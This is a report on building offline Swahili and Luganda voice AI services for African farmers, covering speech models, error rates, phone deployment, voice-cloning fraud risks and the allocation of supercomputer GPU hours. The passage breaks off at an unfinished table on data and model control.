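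The disagreement is about whether ministries mainly lack knowledge or lack the money and staff to deal with dozens of promoters. A good guide helps a great deal and is easy to copy if the main shortage is knowledge, but otherwise more guides just give ministries more to read. The five services in Kenya and Bihar suggest that support for sharing is not enough to make it happen. Their teams met every month and still duplicated much of the work of collecting farm advice, and some partners hesitated to share data that might help a competitor. Work on guides can also overlap. Digital Watch's *Indias AI Leap Policy to Practice with AIP2* (2026) records that another panel in Delhi presented a separate "Global South AI Diffusion Playbook" on the same day.

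A hub also has weaknesses, because a few people choose the projects and a good idea they reject may find no other support. The two approaches can work together, and the Gates Foundation backs both, as a founder of the 100-pathways coalition and a partner in the Ethiopian service. In Kenya, a hub could pay for the local content and field staff that no Indian toolkit can supply. It would first have to agree with the three-country working group on who approaches which ministry. Otherwise, the 15 use cases will join the queue that Mundel described.

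## Building voice services in African languages

Anyone can download most of the software behind the partners' voice services. The developers have mostly tested its parts separately, on recordings made for research, so it is unclear how well the software would serve a farmer on a bad phone line.

### One question, step by step

Take the bean farmer in Embu County whose rains are late. She calls and asks, "Mvua imechelewa, je, nipande maharagwe wiki hii au nisubiri kwanza?" In English this is "The rain is late. Should I plant beans this week, or wait first?" The service then does four things:

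1. A small program works out when she has stopped speaking. If it waits too briefly, it cuts her off when she pauses to think. If it waits too long, the line goes quiet.
2. Speech recognition turns her words into Swahili text.
3. The software adds this text to the conversation so far, so that a follow-up such as "and maize?" makes sense, and passes it to a language model. The model should then look up the Embu forecast and an approved planting calendar.
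4. Speech synthesis reads the answer aloud.

Pipecat, an open-source framework, handles the timing. It divides sound and text into small packages called frames and passes them through a series of programs that each do one job. The programs run at the same time, so the caller hears the start of an answer while the language model is still writing the rest. Pipecat's developers say the delay is usually 500 to 800 milliseconds.

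Other designs can be much slower. Exotel, an Indian telephony company, reports a delay of about 4 seconds for a simple pipeline in its own software, long enough that many callers would think the line had dropped. A version using Gemini Live, a Google model that takes in and produces speech directly, needs about 600 milliseconds. Looking up a forecast takes extra time, but a service can fill it with a phrase such as "let me check".

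### What VoicERA adds to Pipecat

Pipecat is a toolkit for programmers. VoicERA adds what an organisation needs to run a phone line with it: a connection to the telephone network, a database, storage for recordings and a web page for managing calls. EkStep launched VoicERA with the Indian government's language division at the February summit, according to Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Voice AI Space's *voicera_mono_repository* lists the software under an MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. Developers can talk to their service in a web browser before they buy a phone number. VoicERA can also search an organisation's PDF files during a call, which would suit a ministry with many crop manuals.

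VoicERA (spelled "VoiceERA" in its documentation) has interchangeable parts. *Voice Server Service*, part of that documentation, shows a settings file in which a developer names one supplier each for speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis. The example settings use three American companies, with Indian models as alternatives. In January 2026 VoicERA's developers listed support for Indian languages and English only. A Kenyan team would therefore have to write connections for Swahili models, and probably one for a Kenyan phone operator. This is ordinary programming work, and the Hub is preparing a guide to it.

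The software also has fallbacks. If speech recognition fails, the caller hears a request to repeat the question, and if the language model fails, she hears an apology. But these only help when the software detects a failure, and it doesn't detect one when the recogniser confidently transcribes the wrong crop. The service could guard against this by repeating the question back ("You are asking about beans in Embu, is that right?"), which would add a few seconds to each call.

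There is good evidence that automated calls can reach many people in India. EkStep Foundation reports that 20 organisations used 7.4 million minutes of voice AI in January and February 2026 and reached about 5 million people. That averages only about a minute and a half per person, and the software asked the questions. Software can more easily understand a short reply to a known question than a question a farmer chooses.

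### The African models

MsingiAI, a Kenyan company, supplies the Swahili speech models under the name Sauti, which means "voice". Its speech recogniser is based on Whisper, a model that OpenAI trained on many languages. Microsoft's Nairobi laboratory adapted a version of Whisper with 809 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to Swahili and five other Kenyan languages. MsingiAI then trained the adapted model further on Swahili. MsingiAI's *sauti-asr* lists four public datasets, including news broadcasts and sentences read aloud by volunteers, but omits some restricted internal sources.

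Microsoft's intermediate step was valuable because the laboratory tested its work with Kenyan farmers. Microsoft Research's *Paza* describes giving them early Swahili and Kikuyu versions on ordinary mobile phones. The farmers pointed out the most disruptive mistakes, and the researchers used their comments in later training.

MsingiAI has published at least two Sauti speech synthesisers. *Sauti TTS* used only 4.2 hours of recordings from seven speakers, which was possible because it started from a model that could already generate speech. The newer *Sauti TTS V2 (Chatterbox Swahili LoRA)* starts from a different base model and has an MIT licence.

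The Ugandan company Crane AI Labs supplies the language model, Swahili-Gemma. It is a version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters. Crane trained it on machine-written Swahili text that local language experts had checked and corrected, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. The Hub describes Crane's voice software as entirely MIT-licensed, but that cannot include Swahili-Gemma, which Crane releases under Google's terms.

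Crane AI Labs' *swahili-gemma-1b* gives BLEU scores for translating 1,012 English sentences into Swahili. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and is based on how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Swahili-Gemma, which has one billion parameters, scores 27.6, while Google's unmodified models score 10.9 with four billion parameters and 29.4 with 27 billion. At least on this task, Crane's model came close to the quality of one 27 times larger.

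Luganda is further behind. Featherless AI's *Ganda Gemma 1B* reports a BLEU score of 6.99 for Crane AI Labs' Luganda model. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, because the amount of meaning in a word varies between languages, but the gap is large. Crane also makes *Crane Nemo ASR 1.2*, a speech recogniser for Luganda, Shona and Swahili that shortens the wait by transcribing while the person is still talking.

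Translation scores do not measure farming knowledge. Crane warns that Swahili-Gemma has only general knowledge and may need more training for specialised fields. A sensible design would supply a short approved text and use the model only to put the answer into clear Swahili. Swahili-Gemma suits that job because it accepts English, the language of many farm manuals, and always replies in Swahili.

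### How errors add up

The farmer's question has ten words, so each wrong, missing or added word raises the word error rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose the recogniser produces one of these transcripts:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mvua imechelewa nipande **maharage** wiki hii au nisubiri kwanza | "je" missing, one word changed | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | None: "je" only marks a question, and "maharage" is another spelling of "beans" |
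| Mvua **imeenea** je nipande maharagwe wiki hii au nisubiri kwanza | One word changed | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | The rain is now "widespread" instead of late, so the advice could be the opposite of what she needs |

A transcript with a better overall score can still be more dangerous if it gets important words wrong, such as crops, pests, doses and dates. A farm service should therefore also count how often it gets these words right.

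Even a speech recogniser with a low word error rate makes a mistake in most long questions. If it gets each word right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it will transcribe a ten-word question perfectly about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). MsingiAI reports a word error rate of 13.72% on 500 Kenyan recordings. By the same rough calculation, a recogniser with that error rate would transcribe about 23% of ten-word questions without a mistake.

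In real calls, errors cluster on noisy lines, so more questions are transcribed without errors than this calculation predicts. Most errors are also small. MsingiAI's error rate for single characters is 3.88%, so if Swahili words average about six characters, a typical wrong word has fewer than two wrong characters. A good language model can often work out what the caller meant, though a one-billion-parameter model will probably do so less often than a large one.

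The later steps add their own failures. Suppose a service understands 90% of questions, finds the right answer for 90% of those and speaks 95% of its answers clearly. Then about 77% of callers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) hear a correct answer. Almost one in four gets no help or wrong advice, even though each step works at least 90% of the time.

### Is Sauti the best published Swahili system?

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development wrote in a May 2026 release that Sauti "is recognized as the best-published Swahili ASR and TTS globally". It did not say who had recognised this, and later in the release it called Sauti "among the best-published".

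The stronger claim does not hold for speech recognition. Mutisya and Mugane (*Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR*, 2026) report a word error rate of 3.24%, less than a quarter of Sauti's. They first trained a model on recordings with human transcripts and used it to transcribe other Swahili audio. They then trained on the transcripts in which the model had more than 75% confidence, and finished by training on about 11 hours of human-transcribed audio.

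Their figure also calls for some caution because it comes from 1,000 recordings in Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and read speech is easier to transcribe than conversation. Their comparison model, which did not use the machine transcripts, got 17.71% of words wrong. They cite an older system that got only 8.3% wrong, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much their method helps.

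Sauti's score comes from different recordings, so these numbers don't show which system would do better on the same call. Two other models have scores close to Sauti's. Jacaranda Health's *Swahili-English Speech-to-Text (STT) Model* has a rate of 14.7%, and FiniFlow Labs' *SAUTI*, an unrelated product with the same name, has 13.5%. MsingiAI's model could fairly be described as one of several good Swahili recognisers.

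The claim about speech synthesis is even harder to check. MsingiAI tested its newer synthesiser by having speech recognisers transcribe 48 synthesised sentences. Jacaranda Health's recogniser got 13.9% of the words wrong, while OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser got 38.8% wrong on the same audio. Most of that difference must come from the recognisers, so the test is a weak guide to how clear the voice is to a Kenyan listener. A more useful test would be to play the sentences to Swahili speakers over a phone and ask them to write down what they heard.

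*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) already provides a shared test for speech recognition. It compared 52 recognisers on almost 200,000 recordings in 39 African languages, including the Microsoft model that Sauti builds on, but not Sauti itself. Microsoft Research's public *PazaBench Leaderboard* has since grown to 61 languages, and MsingiAI could settle much of the argument by submitting its model.

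### Smaller languages, mixed speech and bad lines

The partners promised services in local languages, and Swahili is one of the easier ones. In the tests by Muchai and colleagues, the most accurate recognisers came from Omnilingual, a family of Meta models that covers more than 1,600 languages. The largest had a median word error rate of 34% across the 39 languages. OpenAI's Whisper large v3, without extra training, had a median of 98%, so it was useless in most of them.

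More accurate transcription also takes longer. The largest Omnilingual model transcribed 7.5 seconds of sound per second on a powerful data-centre chip, so a six-second question would take 0.8 seconds. That is as long as Pipecat's usual total delay, and the language model would not have started yet. A smaller Omnilingual model is about 50 times faster, but its median error rate is 48%.

Training a model on a specific language helps a great deal, but more for some languages than others. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports results for Omnilingual models adapted to spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, not including Swahili. The error rate for Luganda was 11.2%, compared with 27.7% for an unadapted Meta model on a smaller sample. But the rates for Soga and Masaaba, which are also spoken in Uganda, were 42.8% and 45.0%, so a voice service that works well in Luganda may not work well in other Ugandan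 languages.

More recordings are the main remedy, but Microsoft found that accuracy improves little after 150 to 300 hours of transcribed speech. Speech from the setting where the service will be used is especially valuable. When researchers drew 20% of the training material from that setting, the character error rate of some models fell by as much as 83%. A farm service should therefore pay to record farmers asking farm questions, with their consent, before it buys more general speech.

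Many Kenyans mix languages in one sentence. The Embu farmer might really say "Nipande beans this week ama ningoje?", with "beans" and "this week" in English. MsingiAI says that its recogniser does worse on this kind of speech but gives no figure. Its synthesiser also does worse. When the Jacaranda Health recogniser transcribed the synthesiser's speech, it got 9.2% of words wrong in plain Swahili sentences and 27.9% in mixed ones.

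O'Brian (2026), in *Sauti Halisi*, argues that Swahili technology relies too much on the standard language, while people speak Sheng (Nairobi's urban slang) and Swahili mixed with English. O'Brian proposes training one model to turn colloquial speech directly into English text, so that errors in a Swahili transcript cannot carry over into the translation. But staff may then have no Swahili transcript to check when a farmer complains.

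Dialect gets less attention. MsingiAI tested its recogniser on Kenyan Swahili but gives no separate results for the coast, Nairobi or Tanzania. A single average could hide very low accuracy for some groups of callers, so a national service would need separate scores for each region, for women and for older people.

Ordinary phone lines make this harder. They usually carry 8,000 sound samples a second, while Muchai and colleagues tested models on audio at 16,000. Software can raise the sample rate but cannot restore the high sounds the line removed, which help to tell "s" from "f". Muchai and colleagues also did not test the effect of background noise or mixed speech, so for a farmer calling from a market, the models would probably perform worse than they did in the tests. Salifou's *Winning Solution to the Swahili ASR Challenge* describes a small recogniser designed to cope with noise and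 run on the user's device.

### Fitting the models on a phone

A service that runs entirely on the farmer's phone doesn't depend on a bad line or an internet connection, but its models have to fit on the phone. A model with one billion parameters needs 2 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or 0.5 GB at 4 bits.

The saving comes from rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the software stores 0.137 as 0.1. One such error hardly matters, but a model adds and multiplies millions of these numbers for every word, so the errors can add up. Quantisation tools reduce them by choosing a separate scale for each small group of numbers and by keeping sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

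That is why real files are larger than the simple calculation suggests. The versions of Swahili-Gemma that Crane offers include these:

| Version | File size | Crane's description of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.9 GB | Highest |
| 8-bit | 1.0 GB | Very high |
| 4-bit (recommended for most users) | 769 MB | Good |
| 3-bit | 689 MB | Fair |
| 2-bit | 658 MB | Lower |

Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 saves more than a gigabyte. Going down to 2 bits saves only another 111 MB and lowers quality by two grades, which is rarely worth it. Crane describes quality in words instead of scores, and Google DeepMind reports "minimal accuracy loss" without giving a number. Crane could easily measure the loss by repeating its translation test on each version. For farm advice, it should also check whether the smaller versions still copy doses and dates correctly.

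A voice service on a phone needs room for more than the language model. Sauti's recogniser would add about 0.4 GB at 4 bits, and speech synthesis would add more. Crane AI Labs' *Ganda Gemma 1B* recommends at least 3 GB of memory and about 1.2 GB of storage for the phone version of its Luganda language model alone. Many smartphone owners will not have that much space free.

### App, WhatsApp, call or text menu

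The Hub plans for four channels: an app that runs on the phone, WhatsApp, ordinary phone calls and USSD. USSD is the system behind text menus that people open by dialling a short code, as many Africans do for mobile money. The Hub has not published costs for the four channels, so the table compares them only roughly.

| Channel | Phone | Connection | Cost to the user | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
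| App on the phone | Fairly good smartphone | None after the download, except for updates | One large download, then nothing | Almost nothing per question |
| WhatsApp voice message | Any smartphone that runs WhatsApp | Mobile data, which may come and go | A little data | Running the models, plus any messaging fees |
| Ordinary call | Any phone | A steady voice signal | Call charges, unless the line is free | Call time and running the models |
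| USSD menu | Any phone | A basic signal | Often a small fee, sometimes free | Fees to the phone operator |

Ordinary phone calls fit the partners' aims best because they reach people who can't be reached through apps. EkStep puts the full cost of a voice service in India at under 1 rupee a minute, roughly one US cent, but Kenyan operators set their own prices. WhatsApp has the advantage that a voice message can wait for a signal, and users don't mind if the answer takes ten seconds. USSD is reliable but doesn't support speech, so it works better for looking up a bean price than for describing a sick plant.

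A more basic limitation of the offline app is that it cannot provide this week's forecast or today's market price unless the phone has recently been online. It could explain how deep to plant beans, but the Embu farmer's question depends on the coming rain. An app could download a small file of forecasts and prices whenever the phone has a signal and show the user how old the information is. For farmers who rarely have a signal, radio or a visit from a field officer may still be better.

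### What ran at GITEX Kenya

The partners demonstrated their system on stage in May 2026 at GITEX Kenya, a technology fair in Nairobi. According to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, it answered in Swahili and Luganda with no internet connection. In the Swahili version, Sauti handled speech input and output, Swahili-Gemma generated the reply and VoicERA connected them. The examples covered market prices, farming advice and financial services, including software for paying for AI in advance.

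The Hub's account does not make clear what hardware the system ran on. It describes the voice AI as running "entirely on-device" and VoicERA as running on "African edge hardware", which could mean a phone or a small computer beside it. A normal VoicERA installation includes a database and a web dashboard, so the team would have had to strip it down considerably to fit it on a phone. The Hub reports that EkStep's Indian software team had never seen voice AI compressed so far on a mobile phone, so at least some of the system did run on a phone.

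This was good progress for three months' work. Building a Swahili service from parts made in several countries is much of what the February letter proposed, and the demonstration showed that the parts fit together and can run offline. Knowledge also moved in both directions, since EkStep's team took an interest in Crane's compression methods.

A demonstration provides much less evidence of reliability. Presenters know what they will ask and usually speak clearly into a good microphone. Even if the system had correctly answered a random sample of five farmers' questions, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row. The Hub did not publish an error rate, a response time or the model of phone. It said that two companies, Hello Tractor and Shamba Records, were preparing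 pilots with farmers, which could provide these figures.

### Voice cloning and fraud

The demonstration also included voice cloning in Luganda. The model, which Crane trained on the Leonardo supercomputer, can imitate a person's voice from a short recording without further training. A service could use it to speak in the voice of a trusted local radio presenter, with her permission, or to offer a new language without weeks of studio recording.

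Voice cloning also makes fraud easier. FiniFlow Labs' Swahili demo needs only 6 to 30 seconds of someone's speech, about the length of a WhatsApp voice message. A thief could copy the voice of a farmer's son or her cooperative's treasurer and ask her for mobile money. Poor sound on the phone line would hide many of the copy's flaws. A successful advice line could add to the danger by getting people used to trusting an automated voice on the phone. The partners' plan to offer financial services through the same technology could also increase the risk.

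As a safeguard, Crane Voice Studio, the company's online service, puts an inaudible watermark in everything it produces, and anyone can check a recording for it. The company promises a "consent-first" approach to voice cloning, which it lists as coming next. It could, for example, ask the person to read a random sentence aloud and check that the voice matches the sample.

A watermark only helps with audio from tools that add one. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to leave it out, and a farmer with a basic phone has no practical way to check a call. MsingiAI says that Sauti's first synthesiser is not for impersonation or fraud, but that statement would not stop a thief from using it.

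A bank should never accept a voice as proof of identity. An advice line should say at the start of a call that the voice is automated, never ask for a PIN or a payment during the call, and have a well-known number that people can call back. Most farm services don't need voice cloning, because one or two voices recorded under contract with paid speakers would be enough.

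## Getting the computing power to train and run the models

Italy's supercomputer is well suited to training the models behind a voice service, but it can't run them during calls, because programs have to queue to run on it and callers can't wait. The service therefore needs a second source of computing that is available all day and grows with the number of callers.

African developers have had little computing power for training or running models. According to UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, 95% of the continent's AI talent lacked the computing resources for complex tasks. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity.

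### How much computing a voice service needs

The computing power needed for training can be roughly calculated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of input. The recogniser behind Sauti has 809 million parameters and cuts 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 pieces, so each 30-second clip takes about 7 trillion operations. Three hundred hours of speech, about as much as Microsoft found worthwhile, makes 36,000 clips, and going through them ten times takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. One GPU doing a realistic 100 trillion operations a second would finish in about seven hours. Developers repeat the training with different settings, but even 50 attempts would use only about 360 GPU hours.

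Suppose a million farmers each speak to the service for one minute a month, which adds up to about 16,700 hours of speech. The largest Omnilingual recogniser would need about 2,200 GPU hours a month to transcribe it, and the smaller, less accurate version would need about 45. Neither figure includes the computing power a language model would need to write the answers.

Calls also come in bursts. On the morning after the first rain, thousands of farmers may call in the same hour. The operator has to pay for enough processors to serve them all, even though most will be idle at night.

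### What 1.5 million GPU hours can do

Leonardo has nearly 14,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Real AI, a company chosen to build a language model on it. The Italian grant gives African innovators 1.5 million GPU hours, which the Embassy of Italy in New Delhi describes as spread over three years. The arithmetic is simple:

- 1,500,000 ÷ 130 innovators = about 11,500 GPU hours each
- 1,500,000 ÷ 26,280 hours in three years = about 57 GPUs running without pause
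- 57 ÷ 14,000 = about 0.4% of the machine

Leonardo could supply the entire grant of computing time in four and a half days if it ran nothing else. A small company would still find its share useful. Other projects on Leonardo give a rough idea of what can be done with this computing time, once their different units are converted to GPU hours.

NCC Montenegro's *Bridging the Digital Divide* describes a team that used 144,000 core hours to adapt two open language models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to translate between Montenegrin and English. A sample job script in ENCCS's *Access to Leonardo* requests eight processor cores with each GPU, and at that ratio the work would have taken 18,000 GPU hours. Other projects count in node hours, and a Leonardo node has four GPUs. NCC Montenegro's *Uhura Solutions Awarded Extension and Additional HPC Resources on Leonardo Supercomputer* (2026) reports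 4,500 node hours for a company developing AI for finance. EuroHPC JU's *Slovene Sovereign AI* lists 40,000 node hours for a Slovene language model. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* describes the largest of these awards, which is for generating artificial training text in European languages.

| Work on Leonardo | GPU hours | Number of average African shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50 training runs of a speech recogniser (estimate above) | 360 | 0.03 |
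| One average African share | 11,500 | 1 |
| Two models adapted to Montenegrin | 18,000 | 1.6 |
| Uhura Solutions, 12 months | 18,000 | 1.6 |
| Slovene language model, about six months | 160,000 | 14 |
| All 130 African innovators, three years | 1,500,000 | 130 |
| MultiSynt | 3,000,000 | 260 |

Apart from those for the Montenegrin project and the speech estimate, these figures are for computing time awarded, and the projects may have used less. An average share of the African grant is ample for a speech recogniser and roughly enough to adapt one mid-sized language model. It is far too small for a national language model like the Slovene one, which would take more than a tenth of the whole grant. The partnership's voice services are therefore more likely to be short of recordings of farmers than of GPU hours for training.

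### Who received the hours

Most of the 130 came through the Compute Accelerator Programme, which the Hub announced at its Rome launch. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) lists CINECA, Amazon Web Services and the Italian company Almawave among its partners. Entrepreneurs, start-ups and research-led teams from 14 African countries could apply, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators*.

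Applicants chose between two tracks, according to the UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). The "Compute Ready" track had 20 places for companies with a proven market and an immediate need for computing. The "Compute Curious" track had 100 places for younger ventures with "strong potential but limited readiness". Both tracks offered computing, technical mentors and help finding partners abroad.

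More than 300 ventures applied and the organisers accepted 120, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*. The programme ran from November 2025 to April 2026. The other ten innovators in the headline's total of 130 were probably the "infrastructure builders" that Africa Solutions Media Hub counts alongside the two tracks.

Dividing the hours equally would make little sense with this mix. If each of the 100 early-stage ventures used 1,000 hours, the remaining 30 innovators could have almost 47,000 each, enough for some serious work on language models. The announcements don't include a breakdown by company or the rules for dividing the hours. They also don't specify whether the 200 innovators the Hub wants to support by 2028 will share the same 1.5 million hours, which would reduce the average to 7,500 hours.

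### Learning to use Leonardo

A developer who rents a cloud server can usually start work in minutes. Leonardo takes longer to learn:

1. The developer opens an account with CINECA, joins a project that has hours to spend and sets up two-factor login, which CINECA makes compulsory. ICTP-EAIFR's *Tutorial Guide*, from a physics institute in Rwanda, adds security certificates and assumes a Linux or macOS computer.
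2. She copies her data to Italy. Three hundred hours of speech at 16,000 samples a second takes up about 35 GB, which would take four hours to upload at 20 megabits a second.
3. She loads the software. CINECA offers a ready-made set of AI tools, which the user guide *gladia dashboard* recommends as the fastest way to get a model working.
4. She writes a script that states which project will pay, how many GPUs she wants and for how long.
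5. She submits it to Slurm, the program that shares out the machine, and waits.

ENCCS's *Cheatsheet for EuroHPC machines* (2025) explains that Slurm schedules jobs to keep the whole machine busy and raises or lowers each project's priority based on its past usage. A project that has used the machine heavily may therefore wait longer for its next run.

Storage mistakes can waste work and computing time. According to CINECA's training slides, *Leonardo Booster EF*, each user's permanent home folder holds 50 GB, while the large temporary store deletes files after 40 days and has no backup. A team that left its only copy of a trained model there could lose months of work. Reading thousands of small sound files from the wrong kind of storage can also leave GPUs idle while they use up the project's hours.

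Georg Heiler, a researcher at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, calls the difficulty of moving ordinary work onto supercomputers "a genuine barrier" that limits their use to specialists. He is promoting his own tool, but the steps above support his claim. The AI Hub's mentors may therefore matter as much as the computing hours it provides, particularly to the 100 early-stage ventures. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi (2026) reports that future groups will get the training documentation that the first users produced on Leonardo, which should save them some of this trouble.

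### Have the innovators used the hours?

Officials have described the same 1.5 million hours in at least five ways. In February Ambassador Del Monaco called them "distributed", and the embassy in New Delhi wrote that they were "already made available". In March the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *From Turin, the AI Hub Ignites Africa-Europe AI Collaboration and Matchmaking* (2026) described them as "mobilized". In June UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reported that all 130 start-ups had "accessed" GPUs on Leonardo. A web page from the same embassy in Nairobi, which lists events up to late September, gives the figure as "1.5M GPU Hours Deployed".

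The 1.5 million GPU hours described as "deployed" are almost certainly a budget. The figure was the same in February and September, whereas a count of hours used would have risen. To use all those hours between the start of the accelerator in November and the February announcement, the innovators would have had to keep about 620 GPUs busy day and night, and most of the innovators were ventures that the organisers had picked for a beginners' track. That would also have left nothing for the rest of the three years.

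The best public evidence of actual use is from March, when the Nairobi embassy reported that more than 50 start-ups, about four in ten of the 130, were running "live workloads". That figure includes start-ups using either Leonardo or the 3 million dollars in cloud credits from Microsoft and Amazon, so a company running a chatbot on a rented server would count. For voice models, the only confirmed case is Crane AI Labs' Luganda speech synthesiser.

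*Compute Unlocked*, a brief UNDP released in June, describes what companies in the first group have built. Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents it as a record of how supercomputer time, cloud services and international contacts helped start-ups grow. Chestify AI Labs has screened nearly 50,000 patients with software that reads chest X-rays, and DeepLeaf's founder says it serves about five million farmers in eight countries. But profiles that a programme publishes about its own members favour the successes. A company with customers in eight countries would probably have found computing power without the grant, so its reach is weak evidence of what the grant added.

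CINECA could show how much computing time companies are using by publishing the total hours used each quarter and the number of companies that used any. Its job scheduler, Slurm, already keeps a running total of hours for every project.

### Training in Italy, running in Africa

The partners plan to train models in Europe and run them close to users. Moving a finished model is easy. At 16 bits per parameter, the Sauti recogniser takes up about 1.6 GB and would download in about 11 minutes at 20 megabits a second. It can then run without Leonardo, although developers will want to use Leonardo again to train better versions. Sending recordings abroad raises a separate problem about a country's control of its data.

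Reliability is a better reason than speed to run the model in Africa. Local data centres can keep a service going during cable cuts and political disputes, as United Nations University's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* argues. The gain in speed is modest, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to make a round trip over 10,000 km of cable, while the software takes half a second or more to answer.

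The Africa Compute Fund, a member of the Hub's programmes that works on green computing infrastructure, is supposed to help with this part of the plan. It signed agreements with Harmonic Innovation Group in February and IRIS Africa in June to widen access to AI infrastructure. The announcements do not give the number of GPUs it runs, their location or the hourly price. A company that has finished training on Leonardo needs all three details before it can plan a service.

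The June meeting in Bologna also produced a statement of intent on "right-sized" infrastructure. Italian institutions, including the energy research agency ENEA and the University of Torino, will work with the Africa Compute Fund, Horus Labs in Rwanda and Carnegie Mellon University Africa. They plan to research and design better cooling, AI programs that use less energy, and modular data centres that can cope with an unsteady power supply. The plans don't include a specific machine or a date.

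Work on running models on phones is further along. According to Google DeepMind, the first testers of Crane's app, TANO, included teachers, health workers and farmers. Since many people don't own a suitable phone, the Italian company Twist has "expressed interest" in supplying refurbished ones, though this is not a commitment.

### Local machines

Several projects are adding GPUs in Africa without the partnership's help, some of them on a larger scale. Tech.Africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) reports on an installation between Johannesburg and Pretoria. In constant use, its 400 GPUs would provide 3.5 million GPU hours a year, more than twice what African innovators are getting on Leonardo over three years. Cassava Technologies, an African technology group, plans 12,000 GPUs with Nvidia, according to the World Economic Forum. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa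 AI Village at UNGA 80* describes a smaller scheme in Nairobi, where three companies have provided free local computing since September 2025. One of them, Qhala, is a founder of the 100-pathways campaign.

Buying machines is only the start. UNDP (2026) has published a study of six deployments that African countries host themselves, *Local AI compute infrastructure in Africa*, on how to turn an investment in computers into lasting national capability. Its subtitle promises lessons on governance and "effective use", which is where a local machine can most easily go wrong. The cost of each useful hour is:

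total cost ÷ (number of GPUs × hours available × share of time in use)

A machine with 57 GPUs in constant use would provide as many GPU-hours over three years as the entire Leonardo grant. If it were in use only a fifth of the time, it would provide 300,000 GPU-hours, and each would cost five times as much.

A computer can sit unused if the power fails, nobody nearby can repair it, or the people who need it can't get an account. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* (2025) notes that half of Africa's people lack reliable electricity and that data centres bring in most of the workers who install their equipment from abroad. UNDP is setting up small "compute nodes" for start-ups and universities, which will run on renewable energy when it is available. It expects them to cut operating costs by up to 600,000 dollars a year and plans to train local technicians.

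The power problem depends heavily on the size of the facility. Kenya generates around 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak, according to a June 2026 allAfrica report on a stalled $1 billion data centre. At full size, that project would have used more than half of the country's power. The Emirati company G42 reportedly also wanted state guarantees, which would have exposed taxpayers to the risk. A machine with 57 GPUs would draw roughly 57 kilowatts, allowing one kilowatt for each GPU and its cooling, or about one ten-thousandth of Kenya's spare capacity. The national grid could easily supply that, and the operator's main concern would be power cuts at its own site.

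Someone also has to decide which teams get to use the computers first. The Africa Compute Initiative is a Canadian-funded project with a budget of 8.4 million Canadian dollars over 36 months, according to IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*. Participants at its first workshop discussed who should get priority and found that different ideas of fairness can conflict, according to the University of Cape Town's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*. For example, giving every team equal hours leaves beginners with hours they can't use while an experienced team waits.

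### Choosing between them

Crane's team said, "Cloud credits let you experiment. CINECA lets you build." This is fair for a long training run, which would quickly use up a small company's credits. But users share Leonardo and wait their turn, so the Nairobi embassy overstates their access when it calls it "uninterrupted". Cloud credits are better for a trial service, which has to respond immediately.

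| Option | Best for | In its favour | Against it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer time | Training | Many GPUs at once, free to the innovator | Queues, specialist skills, cannot answer live calls | Unspent hours, long queues, finished models that never leave Bologna |
| Cloud credits | Experiments and trial services | Quick to start, easy to expand | They run out, and the service then has to pay full price | Services that close when the credits end |
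| Local servers | Steady daily use by several services | Keep working when an international cable fails | Purchase, power, repairs and staff | Idle GPUs, power cuts, broken parts awaiting a foreign technician |
| Phones | Simple questions where the signal is poor | No server or connection for each question | Small models, old information, the price of a phone | Users who delete the app, versions nobody updates |

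African Business' *Strengthening Africa's AI Foundations* (2025) favours a mixture of local machines and foreign cloud services, and the likely demand for voice services supports that approach. Even with the largest Omnilingual recogniser, a million farmers each speaking for a minute a month would keep only three GPUs busy on average, though the service might need 15 or more in its busiest hour. That is too little demand for any single farm line to justify its own data centre. A Kenyan team could train on Leonardo, use credits for its first season and record how many GPU seconds each answered question takes. If the clinic, school and farm services then pooled their demand, their operators could work out what size of shared machine they needed in Nairobi before anyone bought it.

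## Keeping control of data, models and computers

In February India, Italy and Kenya announced that they would design and deploy "scalable, sovereign AI pathways" across Africa, the Economic Times reported in *India, Italy and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* (2026). The partners have not defined "sovereign", but an outsider can test the claim by asking who owns each part of a service, who can change it and who can withdraw it. The last question matters most in a dispute, because the answer determines whether a Kenyan operator could keep answering calls after a supplier withdrew.

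A voice service has six layers to check: voice recordings, model weights (a model's parameters), connecting software, training computers, inference computers and law. A service that loses its inference computers stops working immediately, but callers may not notice the loss of its training computers for a year.

### The Swahili service shown in May 2026

The table applies the three questions to the service the partners demonstrated at GITEX Kenya. The language model has its own row because its terms differ from those of the speech models.

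| Layer | Who owns it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
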